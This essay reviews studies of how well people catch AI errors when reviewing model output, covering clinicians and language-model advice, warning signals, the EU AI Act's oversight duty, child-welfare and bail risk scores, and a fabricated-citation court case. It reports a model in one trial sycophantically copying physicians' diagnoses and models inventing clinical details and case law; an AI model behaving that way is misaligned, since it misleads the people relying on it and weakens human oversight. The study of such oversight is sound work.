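A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer may have no reason to doubt a wrong one. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This suggests that extra effort would not have made up for missing knowledge, though the encounters were simulated and no patient was at risk. If these clinicians reviewed advice that was right 90% of the time and fixed every error they detected, their review would help only if they overturned less than about 1.8% of the right advice.

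Medical students in another trial gained a great deal from a language model because they lacked knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with the model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right, and none without it were. If the model had named the wrong disease, few of the students would have been able to tell. A doctor who consults a model about an unfamiliar specialty is in much the same position.

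Time pressure makes even knowledgeable doctors check less. Ashoo, a physician, divides a full check into three steps. The doctor confirms that the cited sources exist and contain the claims attributed to them, then judges whether those claims interpret the sources correctly, and then decides whether the conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient. Looking up a citation is quick, but interpreting a study's limits takes much longer. Judging the conclusion can require the doctor to work through the evidence independently, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

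Doctors in Lahore had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so a lack of time cannot fully explain their results. The registration of their trial, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also lists fatigue during long shifts, overconfidence in technology and a weaker sense of responsibility among the likely causes of the bias. The trial did not measure how much each contributed.

People normally take clumsy or muddled writing as a reason to check a text more carefully, but a language model writes false statements as smoothly as true ones. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-structured prose led acute care doctors to trust fabricated research summaries. Errors from older speech-recognition software were probably easier to notice, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. *For the record*, a review of software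 that drafts notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Clinicians sometimes make the wording of AI drafts less certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of consultation notes with the final versions. Where clinicians replaced text, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. But the comparison covers only passages that clinicians chose to change, and it doesn't show whether the added doubt was justified.

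An omission leaves nothing on the page to question, so the doctor has to compare the text with the full record or with a mental list of what should be there. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians looked for missing content in AI-written medical summaries. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. They were marking omissions as part of an experiment, so doctors signing summaries at the end of a shift may well find fewer. With software that flagged possible omissions, the average rose to 79.0%, including omissions that only the software found.

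More knowledge would help a doctor spot a wrong dose, but it may not help much in noticing an omission if the doctor never opens the full record. Similarly, extra time is little help to someone who cannot judge the answer.

### When review improved the result

Doctors improved AI drafts considerably in a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes how 17 eye doctors prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts from a model and nine wrote the documents themselves, using matching templates. Specialists rated the overall quality of each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

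| Document | Unedited AI draft | Doctor alone | Doctor editing the AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts scored higher than either the model or the doctors alone. In the main analysis, the advantage over doctors writing alone was statistically significant only for referral letters. The doctors were working in their own specialty with the whole record available, and the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and weaker than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining people and models when, as here, the people outperformed the model on their own.

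Editing did not clearly save the doctors time. It took about 59 seconds less than writing for summaries and 53 seconds more for referrals, and neither difference was statistically significant. The quality ratings are also weakened because only one specialist rated the documents for each case, and two of the raters had helped write the cases.

A larger set of documents shows both a benefit and a harm of review. Six emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital produced 300 notes by hand and 300 by editing AI drafts, based on 50 patient cases. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for both correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the unedited drafts had scored 4.34 for completeness, so the physicians apparently deleted some useful information along with whatever they corrected, a loss that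 counts toward f in the review formula.

Review can save time when the material is familiar. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes on average to review an AI-written leaflet on jaw disorders and 18.5 minutes to rewrite one themselves. The reviewed leaflets were as accurate as those the clinicians rewrote. Specialists already know the general facts in a leaflet, so they can check it without searching through a patient's history.

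Imperfect review of AI drafts may also be better than having doctors write without them. Rushed doctors often write incomplete discharge summaries. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that drafts generated from health records reduced later safety risks and won clinicians' approval. A doctor who misses an error in a good draft may still send out a safer document than one who writes everything in a hurry.

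### Planted errors and ordinary ones

The errors in the Lahore trial were deliberately introduced, clinically significant and present in half of the affected group's cases. Errors that models make by themselves are often milder. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined 100 summaries by GPT-4 and found hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%. The average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse.

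Serious errors are still common enough to matter. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. The models hallucinated in 1.47% of sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or management. That is about one serious hallucination in 155 sentences. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 12% chance of containing at least one, so a doctor signing 25 such notes a day would see about three notes with a serious hallucination.

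Error rates also vary between tools. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a hospital tool that was connected to patients' records but left most of each record unused and regularly invented clinical details. Doctors still found it easy to use.

Planted errors could make doctors look better or worse at noticing bad advice than they are in practice. When three of six suggestions are faulty, a physician has repeated chances to become suspicious. Serious errors are rarer in ordinary notes, so doctors may be less alert to them. But doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or wait for a test result, which they can't do with a written case. They also have more to lose by trusting the model than participants in an experiment do, and pharmacists and nurses may catch what they miss.

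The children's discharge trial avoids most of these problems because the patients, the errors and the doctors' responsibility were all real. Its doctors caught 55% of the two kinds of error counted, compared with the 15.8% that junior clinicians detected in simulated encounters. The gap cannot be attributed to realism alone, because the studies differ in many other ways. For example, the doctors in the children's trial were checking a record of a patient they had treated, while the junior clinicians were checking medical information.

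That difference affects how often doctors introduce errors as well as how often they correct them. Suppose 1.47% of the statements in a draft are wrong and a doctor corrects 55% of them. The review improves accuracy as long as the doctor introduces errors into less than about 0.8% of the correct statements. A doctor who has just examined the patient can probably stay below that rate when the statements concern symptoms and test results. Advice about an unfamiliar drug is harder to review, because the doctor has no memory of the answer to compare it with.

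## Which ways of arranging human review work better?

Reviewers seem to do best when something points them to a particular decision that may be wrong. Asking them to form their own opinion first did not help in the latest trial of that idea. Of the trials below, only those in Kenya measured patients' health, and they showed no clear improvement.

A hospital can decide when a doctor sees a model's advice and what comes with it, even if it can't quickly teach the doctor enough to check advice about an unfamiliar drug. It can also have the model check the doctor's decision, or have it question the patient and send the doctor a draft to approve.

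### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a problem themselves before they can rely on an AI's answer. The simplest version hides the answer until they have committed to their own. A doctor who has already chosen a drug for the urinary infection should notice if the model recommends a different one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that these methods can reduce overreliance on AI, and people often propose them as a remedy for automation bias.

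A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 casts doubt on this. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI answer at 90% reliability and rejected every one at 0%.

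Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which was expected to improve their performance but did not. In the final block, where all the advice was wrong, their accuracy (which here equals the share of wrong advice they corrected) was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Both groups were small, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

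Most of the physicians also failed to notice that the AI had broken down. Only six (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. A doctor can reject several wrong answers without concluding that the system is faulty or telling anyone.

The task may have made physicians' own first impressions unusually unreliable, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the final block. The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

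### A second opinion, before or after the doctor's own

In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first then had to reconcile their own answer with the model's by themselves. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested having the model help with this step. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each proposed diagnosis, including its own. The physician could then question the model.

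Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI system's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered with ordinary references such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise them. Two physicians marked each response without knowing where it came from.

| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
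|---|---|---|
| Physicians before consulting the model | 75% | not reported separately |
| Physicians, with the model's opinion second | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| Physicians, with the model's opinion first | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| Model alone | 87% | not applicable |

Answers from both arrangements scored higher than the physicians' unaided answers, but not higher than the model's. The 3-point difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

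Judging first seemed to add about a minute per case. This difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the model second. Some of their later gain may therefore come from taking another look at the case rather than from the model. After consulting the model, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

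The model's second opinion was less independent than it looked. The instructions told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both at once. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. This resembles the sycophancy that training on human preferences can produce, and it makes the model less likely to disagree when the physician is wrong. Software could send the model only the case, then withhold its answer until the physician had committed to a diagnosis.

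An earlier trial using the same cases found that an ordinary chatbot did not significantly help physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their structured exchange for the improvement. That is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. In their trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

The model was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the results are weak evidence of how physicians would handle a model that often gave bad advice. One physician did catch a mistake, when the model reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). The written cases also gave physicians every finding in advance, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and examine.

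### Warnings attached to the advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore, which had measured automation bias by planting errors in a model's suggestions, later tested a way to reduce it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted the results in June 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. This time every physician faced the errors, but only one group received warnings about them.

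The warnings had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below it, a coloured signal rated the recommendation for that case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 80% and 70% would average 82% and turn the signal red.

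Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points per case. The trial tested both warnings together against no warning, so it can't show which one helped. The coloured signal probably did more, because it showed physicians where to look, whereas the general reminder alone would give them no way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

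That signal depends on the other models detecting the error. They had a good chance of doing so in this trial, because the researchers had inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made by itself. When a model makes its own mistake, the others may make the same one and rate the bad advice highly. An orange or green light would then make the doctor less suspicious. The next trial should use errors that models make themselves.

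Checking with three models takes computing time but none of the doctor's, although the doctor does need time to act on a red signal. The trial used a fixed session of about 75 minutes for six cases, so it provides little evidence of how this would work in a busy clinic.

### Explanations

A model can also give its reasons, so that the doctor can check them as well as the conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left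 GPT-4's errors in the advice.

| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy alone | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed the advice when it was right | Followed the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

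The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although many doctors are trained to think in such lists. Even when its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

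The study's figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), which would be odd if they were checking the explanation closely.

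Part of the advantage came from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason in steps. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the format made no significant difference.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. The model was wrong in four of the 20 cases. When it gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists rejected its wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time, but they must have corrected fewer than about 37% of them. This limit follows from their overall accuracy, since every group of radiologists scored below the 80% that the model achieved alone. They followed its correct advice at least 90.8% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 73% before counting any corrections, so corrections can have added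 only about 7 percentage points.

The step-by-step explanations take longer to read, averaging 189 words against 63 for the plain diagnosis. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the gain over the control group to 4.6 points, but it remained significant. The study did not assess how much harm the remaining errors could do. The reasoning also may not show how GPT-4 actually reached its answer.

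### Alerts that check the doctor's decision

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides and a model called AI Consult checks for mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the details of the design were worked out by trial and error. Clinicians had to press a button to use an early version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It then shows a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell with advice that the clinician may ignore, or a red alert that covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Even after a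 red alert, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

The timing of the check mattered a great deal. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. Clinicians also began to ignore red alerts when there were too many, so Penda relaxed the rules on incomplete medical histories and kept red for gaps such as missing vital signs.

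Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult's alerts. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult and treatment errors were 13% less common, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

The software achieved this with help from managers. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Visits ended with an unresolved red alert nearly as often among clinicians with the tool as among those who couldn't see the alerts. Managers then began coaching clinicians, circulating examples of useful alerts, and telling each person how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed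 at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from them.

OpenAI, whose model Penda used, paid for the study and helped analyse it. The physicians judged written records, so clearer notes may have made some care look better than it was. They also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. They still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the model's last treatment rating was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

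*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at the same network. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish any benefit, though it makes a large one unlikely.

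The notes did improve. An expert panel was more likely to approve the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without the tool, and running the model cost about four US cents per patient.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them. It rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 72% of cases. Here clinicians usually erred by relying too little on the model, which is the opposite of automation bias.

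The two studies' results may differ partly because of management, as the randomised trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool. The studies also measured different outcomes. Fewer documented errors do not necessarily lead to fewer failed treatments, since many infections seen in primary care clear up despite a mistake. With failures this rare, detecting a modest effect on serious events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. The follow-up was also too short to show whether better treatment of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure had helped patients.

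### Signing off an interview conducted by AI

Google researchers have tested an arrangement in which the model does more of the work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate program checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

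A primary care doctor reviews all this later, when convenient. The doctor sees the full conversation beside the note and can edit the note or the message. The patient receives nothing until the doctor approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor remains accountable for the decision.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted interviews under the same restrictions, and experienced doctors reviewed their work too. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries and proposed plans above those of both groups. The final decisions after review were also better with g-AMIE. Reviewing took doctors less time than full consultations had in an earlier study, though that comparison was not randomised.

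The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had to take histories without giving advice, which they don't normally do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of restricted interview. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

Better final decisions don't necessarily mean better review, either. A reviewer who approves a good draft without reading it will look more successful than one who repairs most of a poor draft. The study's illustration of the review screen shows a note that failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. In this study, reviewers must notice such omissions without having met the patient.

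### Why the results differ

The quality of the model explains some of the contrast. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study consulted a model that scored 12 points higher than they did, so its influence usually helped them. Showing the model's opinion first would be riskier if the model were weaker than the doctor. But model quality can't explain the heart-sound trial, in which physicians who saw the AI's answer first did better even when that answer was always wrong. That result may be due to chance, or perhaps physicians who had already committed to an answer listened less carefully the second time.

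A clinical officer who treats every kind of illness has more to gain from a second opinion than a specialist does, but specialists can benefit too. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists judging cases in their own subspecialty gained 13 points from step-by-step advice. Specialists may rarely need a model for basic knowledge, but they still make errors that it can help with.

Tasks also differ in what a reviewer can do about a warning. If AI Consult flags a missing temperature, the clinician can measure it in a minute. If a red light appears beside a diagnosis in a written case, the physician can only think again, with no new facts or knowledge.

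The most promising reviews give the reviewer information the model lacks. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, examined an infant with a stethoscope and heard a whooshing sound in the chest, which the model could not have heard. She credits AI Consult with helping her find a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

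Most of the trials removed this advantage by giving the physician and the model the same written case. The asynchronous design also removes it in practice, because the reviewing doctor knows little that isn't in g-AMIE's transcript. It is therefore important for reviewers to call the patient back when information is missing, even though each call uses some of the time the design saves.

Because so much depends on local conditions, a hospital can't assume an arrangement will work as well as it did in a trial. Neely proposes inserting known errors into the advice that reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 46% and 74%. The hospital would also have to count how often reviewers overturned sound advice, and remove any planted errors they missed before the advice reached a patient.

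## Does a duty of human review work in courts, police forces and welfare offices?

A law can require an official to review an AI system's output, but it can't ensure that the official notices a mistake. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania corrected many wrong risk scores, but American judges given comparable scores have often overridden them in ways that made decisions harsher and less equal. The difference matters because many governments allow high-stakes software only if a person makes the final decision.

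### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out a duty of human review for "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among these systems those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. In a welfare office, for example, software might flag some benefit claims as probable fraud, while an officer decides whether to stop the payments.

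The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the software's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the welfare office to carry out, or both.

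The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the officer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the software in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
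- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it safely.

Article 14 requires that the officer be able to do these things, but it sets no minimum share of wrong flags that the officer must catch. A checklist could confirm that the software has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but finding out whether officers stop the right payments would require an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to costly studies of this kind.

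A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person independently rejected 60% of false matches, the pair would reject 84%. In practice the second check would probably add less, because two officers are likely to make mistakes on the same faces. European or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

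Article 26 also requires the welfare office itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, including law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed the start to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

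*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that made the change, cites late technical standards and slow national preparations as reasons. The AI Act presumes that a provider who follows an official standard meets the corresponding requirement. But by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so providers had no official standard for human oversight.

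The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Article 14, but the amending law weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a duty of human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

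An agency can avoid the first kind of rule by having an official approve every output without considering it. Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but the person who has to request it has already lost a benefit and may not know that the right exists.

Giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem if they judge the software badly. Police in London, for example, believed facial-recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. None of the documents defined "meaningful" involvement. They suggested that officials should understand how the algorithm works, but in the experiments Green cites, explanations often led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

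Green's second objection is that a duty of review makes a bad tool look safe and shifts the blame to the person using it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

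Even careful officers using such a system would mostly pursue the wrong people. In 1,000 matches, 40 would be right and 960 wrong. If officers rejected 90% of the wrong matches and kept 90% of the right ones, they would remove 864 mistakes but still act on 96 wrong matches and only 36 right ones. Nearly three-quarters of the people they pursued would be the wrong ones.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, the reoffending score, as long as they used their own judgement. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any.

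Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and to give evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that the proposed form of review works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. If officials would have to override the algorithm often because it is inaccurate, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

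Green's evidence predates the spread of language models in government and mostly concerns risk scores and similar predictions. Imperfect review may still be worth having, as the Detroit arithmetic suggests, and Green's evidence doesn't rule that out. But an agency that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to show how many errors its reviewers catch, and few of the documents required that.

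### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided rare evidence of how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

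The county later discovered that some database queries had sent the tool zeros in place of the correct values, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

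Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports before and after it was introduced, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score was in the range for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They were also more likely to overrule the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had labelled mandatory by mistake. In the earlier review formula, this means they overturned 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones. They had some ability to tell wrong labels from right ones, but most families with a wrong label were still investigated.

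Workers did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Opening a case is also a staff judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger, but the difference suggests that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk.

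De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers had heard the call, which was not part of the tool's input, and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so staff hired later might rely on it more.

The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these features mattered. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Workers may not have recognised individual scores as wrong. They may have given the call and the records enough weight that a faulty score changed few of their decisions, which would have the same result for a family as spotting the error.

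The county had defended the tool partly by saying that workers were willing to use their own discretion. Green distrusts this sort of assurance, but the evidence here supports it to some extent, and Green acknowledges the study as an exception.

### Judges who override risk scores

Judges in several American jurisdictions also depart from risk scores, but with worse results. Before a trial, a low score may lead to a recommendation to release a defendant who is considered unlikely to reoffend or miss a court date. In the studies Green reviewed, judges frequently overrode such recommendations and detained the defendant. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial gaps in detention.

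De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how this happened in Kentucky, where Alex Albright studied bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and individual judges were more likely to override a low or moderate score when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool did not significantly widen or narrow racial disparities.

It is hard to prove that a judge was wrong to override a score. If a judge detains someone scored as safe to release, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Judges also have to weigh matters that the score leaves out, and two defendants with the same score may differ in ways only the judge can see. But frequent overrides are not evidence of good review, because a judge who overrides scores at random would also produce them. Some official guidance nonetheless treats them as a sign that human involvement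 is real.

A study of sentencing in Maryland comes closer to measuring whether judges notice errors, because human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to accept those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Hotline workers, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low.

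Incentives may explain some of these patterns. Judges may face public criticism if a defendant they release commits a crime, while a needless detention rarely attracts attention. Hotline workers face a similar risk if they ignore a child in danger. But these incentives don't explain the Maryland judges' leniency, so local rules and habits probably matter too.

### When the model does the reviewer's own work

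A risk score is one number that an official can weigh against other facts. A language model may instead summarise a whole case file or assess a suspect, which is work the official would otherwise do. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use policing to argue that human review of such work is incoherent. To find an error, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently. An officer who already knows it didn't need the model, and one who has to work it out is repeating the model's work, so the model doesn't save the promised time.

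Relins and Birks think review can work for narrow tools, because the officer only has to decide whether a score makes sense in a wider context. Green's evidence is a problem for this view, since police in London and judges in America were reviewing narrow tools. The hotline workers fit the view better, because they had heard the call and knew relevant information that the score did not include.

The argument about general-purpose models holds only if checking an analysis is about as hard as producing it, which is true for some errors but not others. Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to read a case file and 20 to write a summary, and a model can write the summary in seconds. The officer might check the summary's names, dates and quotations against the file in 10 minutes, saving 50 of the 60 minutes. To find out whether the summary left out something important, the officer has to read the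 file, which takes 40 minutes and saves at most 20.

Judgements are even harder to verify, and Relins and Birks are right that no simple check settles them. If the summary describes a teenager as aggressive rather than frightened, the officer may have to reread the witness statements and could still reasonably disagree with a colleague.

Their claim that the model is redundant if the officer can do the analysis alone is less convincing, because officers make mistakes too and a second analysis may catch some of them. A police force could have a model check officers' own analyses, as the Nairobi clinics did with clinicians' decisions, but it would lose most of the labour savings.

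Professionals sometimes skip even an easy check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered in minutes that the decisions did not exist. The opposing lawyers, who had a reason to search for mistakes, reported that they could not find them. But a person refused a benefit often has no lawyer to check the agency's reasoning.

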